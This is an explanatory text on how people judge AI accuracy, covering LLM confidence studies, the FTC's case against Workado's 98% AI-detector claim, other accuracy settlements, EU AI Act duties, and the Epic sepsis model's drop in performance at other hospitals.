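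Chatbots usually answer without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared such judgments with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all since superseded, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

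People's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, their errors were mostly overestimates. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one was 59–60% for participants and 75–78% for the models' own probabilities, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes, but little of it reached the participants.

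Part of the overestimate may reflect a shift that Steyvers and colleagues created when they selected their questions. They chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which gave them an unusually large share of hard ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its set and PaLM2 on 50%. Participants who expected the models to do as well as they did on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident on this set. The selection doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

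In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that the models had rewritten to open with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The answers included a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Both wording and length strongly affected people's estimates. Longer explanations raised the estimates but didn't make people better at telling which answers were correct. An explanation can help a reader who can check its reasoning, but these participants mostly couldn't. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

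The researchers then picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. According to UC Irvine's summary of the research (2025), chatbots did not add such wording automatically. Matching the wording to a model's internal confidence would also reproduce any error in that confidence, so wording that worked well on familiar questions could become too confident after a distribution shift.

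### Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary classifiers tend to report high confidence whatever the input. One remedy is to train a model to give low scores to inputs outside its training categories. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) describes calibrated classification models, which developers train with a modified objective on examples from both inside and outside those categories.

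Meyers and colleagues had 130 people check the labels that either an ordinary or a calibrated model gave to pictures of cats and dogs. A green border marked confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border marked lower confidence. People with the calibrated model wrote more than four times as often as the others that their model was accurate when it was confident. They also complained less about unreliability, so they had apparently noticed that the borders were informative. But all the pictures showed cats or dogs, so the experiment didn't test the unfamiliar inputs that this kind of calibrated model is designed to handle.

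*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) did include unfamiliar inputs. Another 130 people saw five screens of 15 pictures and had 18 seconds per screen to correct the model's labels to "cat", "dog" or "other". Each screen had five mislabeled pictures, all with yellow borders. One group's mislabeled pictures showed cats and dogs, while the other group's showed squirrels and other small mammals that the model had labeled as cats or dogs.

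People in the squirrel group rated their understanding of the model's process higher, averaging 3.18 out of 5 against 2.85. Their comments suggest this was because they knew the model had learned only cats and dogs, which gave its trouble with squirrels an obvious cause. The other group had to guess at causes such as lighting or breed. The two groups didn't differ clearly in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it. Yet the squirrel group corrected fewer of the five errors per screen, 4.25 against 4.57, and spent about half a second less on each correction.

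Harris and colleagues suggest that people who understood the model became complacent and looked less carefully, or that they traded accuracy for speed. They add that the difference is small and may be due to chance. Complacency doesn't fit the task well, because every error had a yellow border. Someone who trusted the borders and ignored the green pictures would still have seen every error. The squirrel group must have left some yellow pictures uncorrected. Perhaps some people saw a squirrel labeled "cat" as a limit of the model rather than a mistake for them to fix, or thought the yellow border had already dealt with it, but the researchers didn't ask them.

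The result also doesn't show that low confidence on unfamiliar inputs harms performance, because no group saw squirrels labeled with high confidence. Harris and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did better and decided faster with calibrated models than with ordinary ones.

Some participants worked out that the borders were reliable but still didn't use them. One quickly noticed that only low-confidence labels were wrong, but "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". Participants had little more than a second per picture, so checking those with green borders left less time to correct those with yellow borders.

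## The Workado text detector and the law on accuracy claims

Researchers chose the accuracy figures that people saw in the experiments above, but buyers of a commercial system usually get the figure from its seller, who gains from a high one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against sellers whose figures are false or unsupported. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, an Arizona company that had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing.

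### A figure from the wrong kind of text

Workado offered the detector on its website from November 2022. It was free within limits, and Workado later also sold a subscription for $49 a month. The main customers were advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. They pasted in a text, and the tool colored each sentence red, orange or green according to how much it read like AI.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado neither built nor tested the model behind its text detector. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data contained no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, although Workado advertised both. Workado also said its detector recognized text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but the training data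 included nothing from any of them.

The students tested the model on held-out data and published separate results for academic and non-academic text. Workado's 98.3% figure came from the academic results. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written items.

The FTC does not dispute the 98.3% result for research abstracts. The claim became false when Workado applied that figure to marketing copy. Advertisements differ from abstracts partly in subject and style, which is covariate shift. There may also be concept shift, if smooth, generic sentences suggest AI in an abstract but are normal in an advertisement. The FTC cites no test on marketing copy, so the detector's true accuracy for most of Workado's customers is unknown.

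Customers who pasted in their own writing could have noticed mistakes, because they knew a person had written it. But Workado's website told them that the detector was so good, "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". Anyone who believed this would take a false alarm as a sign that the detector worked well. Workado also offered a paraphrasing tool to fix flagged text, so false alarms could bring the company business.

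### What the 53% measures

The FTC's press release gives the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% and quotes Chris Mufarrige, the director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, as saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, however, 53.2% is only the share of AI-written text that the model correctly identified. Accuracy also depends on how often it correctly identified human writing.

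The complaint's two figures allow an estimate of that share, h. It assumes that both figures come from the same test and that half the test items were AI-written, as in the training data:

(0.532 + h) / 2 = 0.745, so h = 0.958

On this estimate, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half of them. If the academic test was also evenly split, its 98.3% accuracy means that the two error rates added up to 3.4 percentage points, so the model caught at least 96.6% of the AI-written abstracts. Outside academic writing, the model apparently became much worse at recognizing AI text but only slightly more likely to wrongly flag human text.

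The coin toss is a fair comparison for one user the FTC describes in the complaint, a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether it will pass as human. The detector is correct about 53% of the time for that user. It is correct 74.5% of the time if half the texts are AI-written, and about 87% if a fifth are. That last figure is only about seven points higher than the 80% a tool would score by never flagging anything.

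### What a flag on an essay means

Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, of which 20 are AI-written. Assume for illustration that the detector makes errors at the same rate on both kinds of text. At 98% accuracy, it flags 19.6 of the AI-written essays and 1.6 of the 80 human ones on average, so the chance that a flag is right is

19.6 / (19.6 + 1.6) = 92%

At 53% accuracy, it flags 10.6 AI-written essays and 37.6 human ones, and a flag is right 22% of the time. That is barely more than the 20% chance that an essay picked at random is AI-written. But the complaint's figures suggest that the error rates were far from equal, which changes the result considerably:

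| Assumption | AI essays flagged | AI essays missed | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% accuracy on both kinds | 19.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 53% accuracy on both kinds | 10.6 | 9.4 | 37.6 | 22% |
| 74.5% accuracy on both kinds | 14.9 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 42% |
| Catches 53.2% of AI text, clears 95.8% of human text | 10.6 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 76% |

Under the last row's assumptions, a teacher who believed the advertisement would expect about one in 13 flagged students to be innocent, when the real proportion was about one in four. The teacher would also be too confident about the essays that passed, because about 11% of them would be AI-written, rather than the 0.5% expected from the advertised accuracy.

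The 76% figure depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags human essays and on how many essays are AI-written. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of human essays instead of 4%, the figure would fall to 57%. If the rate stayed at 4% but only five of the 100 essays were AI-written, the figure would fall to 40%, and even with a detector whose true accuracy was 98%, only 72% of flags would be correct. Student essays may also resemble research abstracts more than advertisements do, so the detector might do better on them.

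Other disputes over accuracy involve the same distinction. *Workado, LLC., FTC File No. 232-3092* (2025), a letter to the FTC from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest group, mentions Flock Safety's gunshot detector. Flock claimed 90% accuracy, but a news report put confirmed false positives at 34% over several months in 2023. If the 34% is a share of all alerts, both figures can be true, because that share also depends on how often anyone fires a gun.

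### The legal standard for an accuracy claim

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that any customer acted on the claim. Sellers also need a reasonable basis for factual claims. In guidance for companies that sell facial recognition, the FTC (2024) says they must have proof when they make a claim and that later testing isn't enough.

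The FTC charged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado couldn't substantiate it when the company made it. On the second ground, Workado would have broken the law even if the detector was 98% accurate on marketing copy, because it had no evidence of this at the time. A sound test on a narrow kind of data doesn't support a broad claim, so a seller can either test the system on the data its customers will use or narrow the claim. The students' results would have supported advertising 98% accuracy on research abstracts, though few marketers would have wanted a detector for that purpose.

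Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued its final order on August 21, 2025. For 20 years, Workado may make claims about how well any of its products detects AI-made content only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

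Workado must have this evidence each time it repeats a claim, and the evidence must be recent enough to support it. This matters for text detectors because new language models keep changing what AI-written text looks like. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a University of Waterloo thesis, found that a leading detector that needs no labeled training examples failed on text from newer models. Detectors trained on labeled examples worked well on text like their training data, but their performance was uneven when applied to text from other generations of models. An honestly reported figure from an old test may therefore no longer support the same claim.

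The order also requires Workado to keep records of any test it relies on, including the test data and their source, the share of each kind of text, the steps taken to keep training and test data apart, and the reasons the data suit the product's expected uses. These records address much the same issues as Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions for trusting a test score. Workado must also keep its confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong answers for each category. Such a table would show if a detector with a respectable overall accuracy was missing half of the AI-written text.

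Customers will not necessarily see any of this. The FTC's official analysis for public comment, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include that duty, although its first provision still refers to such a duty by title.

Workado must email everyone who subscribed to its detection products. In wording set by the order, the company explains that it claimed 98% accuracy, that the FTC says it lacked proof, and that it has stopped making the claim. The email doesn't mention the 74.5% and 53.2% figures or the academic training data, so subscribers don't learn what accuracy to expect. People who used only the free version get no email, and the order doesn't provide for refunds.

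EPIC asked the FTC to require independent testing, arguing that ordinary consumers cannot check a company's claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, also asked for this and wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the order already required sufficient evidence, which could include independent tests.

Independent testing alone would not have prevented the false claim, because the 98.3% already came from outside the company, as did the lower figures that the FTC used against it. Workado chose the wrong result to advertise. An outside tester would have helped only by using the kinds of text that customers submit, and the order's record-keeping rules already encourage Workado to do this. Still, EPIC's proposal had the advantage that someone other than the seller would have judged whether the test data were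 suitable before the claim reached customers.

### Facial recognition and hospital summaries

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sells facial recognition software for uses such as home security. It claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, showed no gender or racial bias, was trained on millions of faces and could not be fooled by a photograph or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its performance claims. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, writes that the training claim was wrong and puts the real number of faces at 100,000.

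As in Workado's case, there was relevant evidence, and it went against the company's claims. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory that tests facial recognition. The FTC notes in its complaint that error rates in those tests differed by sex and region of birth. The algorithms also did not make the top 100 in December 2023 on one measure, how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person.

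A claim of zero bias implies that accuracy won't depend on who is in front of the camera. If error rates differ between groups, overall accuracy changes with the mix of people, as it did with the mix of easy and hard cases in the office example.

The FTC issued its final order in mid-January 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The order prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fake faces. IntelliVision must have competent and reliable testing to support any claim about these.

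Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software seriously invents content) of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company and reported that an investigation had found its figures "likely inaccurate". The announcement gives no corrected rate.

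Such a low rate takes an enormous amount of checking to support. If it refers to the share of summaries with a severe error, a company would need to check n summaries and find no such error in any of them, with n large enough that

(1 − 1/100,000)^n ≤ 0.05

This gives an n of about 300,000. With fewer summaries, a system whose real error rate was above one in 100,000 could have more than a 5% chance of passing. The checkers would also have to catch every serious error, and the summaries would have to resemble those at the hospital buying the system. This is the evidence needed to support the claim, but the Attorney General did not publish how Pieces had tested its software, so we cannot tell where the company's evidence fell short.

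Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how much to rely on those products. The HIPAA Journal reports that the company must also disclose known or reasonably knowable risks and any misuse that makes inaccurate output more likely. The agreement lasts five years. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

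The Texas settlement is the only one of the three that directly addresses what users do with the product. Both agencies' cases concern misleading or unsupported claims, and neither agency published any measurement of users' reliance, such as how often marketers trusted a green sentence or nurses skipped checking a summary. Mufarrige said consumers trusted Workado's detector, but the FTC cites no survey or usage data in the complaint. The experiments on false labels suggest that an inflated figure can increase reliance somewhat, though none involved these products.

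### Mandatory figures in the EU

In the US, a company must substantiate an accuracy figure only if it publishes one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy. Article 15 requires them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and state the accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must give the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and provide information about the training and test data.

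These duties only partly cover accuracy on data unlike the test data. A provider must warn of a foreseeable drop but need not measure it. If the Norwegian students' model were part of a high-risk system, its provider would have to disclose that accuracy falls on non-academic text. Saying that results may be worse on such text might be enough, without giving the 74.5% figure. A regulator could object that a figure from research abstracts is not the accuracy a marketer can expect. Article 10 supports that objection, since it requires test data to reflect the setting where people will use the system. Providers need not warn of a shift that nobody could foresee, but they must keep monitoring performance after a sale.

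The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no standard metric. By the estimates above, the provider of a text detector could get an accuracy of 53%, 74.5% or 87% for the same model by changing the share of AI-written texts in the test. Providers give the instructions to the organizations that use a system, but not necessarily to the students or patients it is used to assess.

Most detectors like Workado's would not count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems for detecting prohibited behavior by students during tests, but it is unclear whether that extends to essays written at home. Software for marketers is not on the list. A provider's advertising helps determine a system's intended purpose, so Workado's references to professors grading essays might have affected whether its detector counted as high-risk.

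The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively.

### Does an official figure help?

The main argument for requiring sellers to publish accuracy figures is that buyers can't produce their own. A school would need hundreds of essays of known origin to test a detector, while the seller can run one test for all its customers. Sellers who are free to choose will tend to publish only their good results. Knowing that a figure is low can also change behavior. In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants followed a poor advisor less often after learning how accurate it was.

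However, a figure required by law may look like one the government has checked. The AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the uses on its high-risk list, so a declared accuracy of 98% could have had no more outside scrutiny than an advertised one. Users might still trust the declared figure more. Rechkemmer and Yin suspected that people treat an accuracy figure as a fact, and an official setting could strengthen that tendency. This is conjecture, since none of the experiments above compared an official figure with an advertised one.

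If the declared figure holds for the user's own cases, extra trust in it does no harm. The danger arises when the only figure given was measured on a different population. A rule requiring results for each main type of use would reduce that danger. A marketer who saw 98.3% for research abstracts beside 74.5% for other text would at least know which figure applied to their work. Researchers have tested whether people make good use of such details, though with other forms of disclosure.

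## The Epic sepsis model: accuracy that did not carry over to other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize it while it is still developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model meant to warn hospital staff sooner, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported performance of 76% to 83% in its information sheet, but researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and got 63%.

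### From a score to an alert

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a regression formula that combines facts from a patient's record, including some of the clinicians' orders, into a score from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic fitted the formula to pooled records from three anonymous health care organizations. The model updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets, an alert prompts staff to check the patient for sepsis.

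Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and Michigan used six. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the health system's committee on clinical AI, describes the score as the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. On that reading, a patient with a score of six has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time, so a hospital using that threshold should expect many false alarms.

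### What Michigan measured

Singh, Andrew Wong and others published their evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019. According to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from NHLBI, the US institute that funded the research, 2,552 of the hospitalizations involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these, although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

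The 63% and Epic's 76% to 83% are values of the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. An AUC of 63% doesn't mean that the model detects 63% of cases. That share is its sensitivity, which was only 33%. The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives it as 12%. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, the results work out roughly as follows:

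| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 776 | 934 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The model's accuracy in the ordinary sense was (22 + 776) / 1,000, or about 80%. A system that never sent an alert would have scored 93%, which is why researchers rarely judge such models by accuracy. The useful comparison for staff is between the first two columns, where about 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 5% of those without one. An alert was therefore weak evidence of sepsis.

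### Three causes of the gap

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Changing the definition alone changes the right answer for some patients.

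In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared one set of scores from Epic's later model with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. They also cite a study by Cull and colleagues that found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model when diagnosis codes defined sepsis. That matches the top of the range Epic reported, although the patients came from elsewhere.

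Another cause is that the model could use signs that treatment had already begun. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to predict what the doctor already knows. Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020. They kept the patients and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which scores they counted:

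| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Alerts issued before those orders were right 5% of the time. Since 4.9% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

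Some of the last drop comes from having less information earlier in a stay, rather than from the model's use of treatment signs. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the shortage of data hurt both models equally, it explains 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop in AUC, and dependence on treatment signs explains the other 0.06.

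The remaining cause is a difference between patients. The best evidence comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), in which the original model ran in the background at four US health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, even though the definition of sepsis was the same everywhere. A figure of 76% to 83% could therefore be about right for one hospital and far too high for another. It is still unclear how much each cause contributed to the gap in 2021. Working that out would require applying Michigan's definition and timing to the patients in Epic's development data.

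### Sicker patients and a pandemic

In a 2023 study, Lyons and colleagues examined why the model's performance varied so much, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to detect in very sick people, who may have many of the same signs for other reasons. They concluded that the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

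Dutta and colleagues' results for the later model fit this explanation. Its AUC was 0.92 among patients the emergency department sent home and 0.75 among those it admitted. The overall AUC was 0.89 because two-thirds of the encounters were in the first group. As with the mix of easy and hard cases in the office example, adding many healthier patients to the test raises the score without making the model better at judging the sick ones.

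The mix of patients can also change within a hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and during the first wave of COVID-19. Three weeks before each health system's first case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

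Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients, but that can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients had triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker than those the hospitals had treated before, or ill in a different way.

The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. But they point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and that even correct alerts can overwhelm a busy ward. Nurses at Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020.

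### Epic's reply and the revised model

Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic objected to the Michigan team's low alert threshold and pointed to a study linking the model to fewer deaths. The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan actually used a threshold of six, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model already missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at six and would have missed more. It also wouldn't have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold.

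The argument about deaths deserves more weight, because a poor predictor can still help if it makes staff check on patients more often. In 2023 Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one health system introduced alerts from the model. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison is open to bias. The study identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff who are paying more attention to sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. It covered sepsis alert systems in general, so it provides little evidence about Epic's model.

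In 2022 Epic released a new version, for which it reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. This time an outside evaluation roughly confirmed the developer's figure. Wong and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, after each had adjusted the model to its own patients. The new version beat the old one at all four.

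The alerts were still mostly false. To compare the four health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases. Their rates give approximately these counts per 1,000 encounters:

| Health system | Threshold | AUC | Sepsis cases | Caught | False alerts | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | 160 | 13% |
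| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | 110 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 35 | 21 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | 43 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but only the third-highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was rarest there. A given score also means different things at different hospitals, so if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The counts leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before an essential blood test was available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

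The model's measured accuracy depends on both where researchers test it and how they count its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not retrained the model. When they used each patient's peak score, as most evaluations do, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

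Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it uses the time sepsis began to choose which scores to count. Wong and colleagues also used an alternative method, assessing individual predictions over the following 12 hours, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. The Massachusetts result may be lower partly because the hospitals used the unadjusted version of the model, and partly because comparing patients at the same hour of their stay is a harder test.

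It is also unclear how much the new version still depends on clinicians' suspicions. At Dutta and colleagues' hospitals, excluding scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference. But when they excluded scores from after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors also commonly order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition used to train the model. That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance was not significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis.

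Even a correct alert may come too late. In the four health systems, correct alerts came a median of 2 to 10 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before patients met those criteria in the cases they read.

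### How clinicians respond to the alerts

Most of this research evaluated the model and not the people using it. The nurses' complaints at Michigan are the clearest sign of lost confidence, but they were informal reports, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure trust or how often anyone ignored an alert. The hospital made the decision to switch the alerts off. More than 100 other organizations were still running the old model in August 2025 despite the published failures, but the evaluations don't establish whether that reflects trust, the cost of switching or good local results.

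Patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used the model, according to a study by Burgin and colleagues that Kamran and colleagues cite. Staff may have disregarded the alerts, or they may have started treatment before the alerts arrived. Another study, described by Becker's Hospital Review, supports the second explanation because it found that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". In an interview with CAP Today, a doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital estimated that staff responded to 50% to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes, but this is a rough figure for one hospital, and the alerts were not necessarily Epic's.

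Ignoring many of these alerts can be reasonable. Staff must check about eight patients to find one with sepsis if 12% of alerts are right, or 25 if only 4% are. Sepsis can kill, so a quick look at 25 patients might still be justified, but not if it takes a nurse away from others who are more likely to need help. Low trust in an alert that is right 4% of the time is well calibrated. It becomes harmful if staff stop looking at all, or if they distrust a better model that sends alerts through the same system just as much.

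Alerts that follow a doctor's suspicion could have the opposite effect on trust. Lu and Yin found that people who get no feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with their confident answers. A sepsis model that reacts to doctors' orders will often agree with the doctors, so it may seem accurate to them while giving them no new information. None of the sepsis evaluations tested this.

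### Diagnosing with a biased model

Experiments have measured how far clinicians follow a wrong AI output about a diagnosis they are already trying to make. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

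The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap that explained the prediction by marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it.

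| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that was really detecting age, and its heatmap highlighted bone density and ignored the lungs. Yet heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the improvement could be chance, though the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Even with heatmaps, clinicians were clearly less accurate than without AI.

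The harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit from a standard one. If these averages held in practice, a tool that gave such predictions for more than about one patient in five would lower clinicians' accuracy overall:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 259 clinicians decided whether to give each of three treatments. Where the model's predictions were nearly all wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing the predictions. Hiding the wrong predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed it.

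Clinicians' accuracy dropped to 50%, but it would have dropped to about 11% if they had always followed the model, because only about 11% of its predictions in this group were right. A score of 50% is what one would expect if they had followed it in roughly a quarter of these decisions and used their own judgment in the rest. Neither experiment varied a stated accuracy, so the two experiments show how experts react to wrong outputs, but not whether an inflated accuracy figure makes experts more likely to accept those outputs.

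### Ignoring one error and accepting another

Clinicians may therefore dismiss sepsis alerts yet follow a biased diagnosis. Any explanation is partly conjecture because the evidence comes from different tools and settings, but differences between the two kinds of error could help explain it.

Staff can usually tell when a sepsis alert is false, because someone examines the patient and finds no sepsis. After many false alerts, they have seen for themselves that the model's accuracy is low. Three biased predictions in a survey don't give respondents that experience. In practice, a wrong diagnosis may also stay hidden for days, especially if the patient recovers for some other reason.

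An alert also interrupts staff and gives them extra work, so dismissing it saves time. A predicted diagnosis arrives while the clinician is already considering the same question, so accepting it is easier than rejecting it. The prediction is often plausible too, since many 80-year-olds with breathing trouble do have pneumonia. Clinicians in the 2023 experiment were right only 73% of the time on their own, so they had good reason to take a second opinion seriously.

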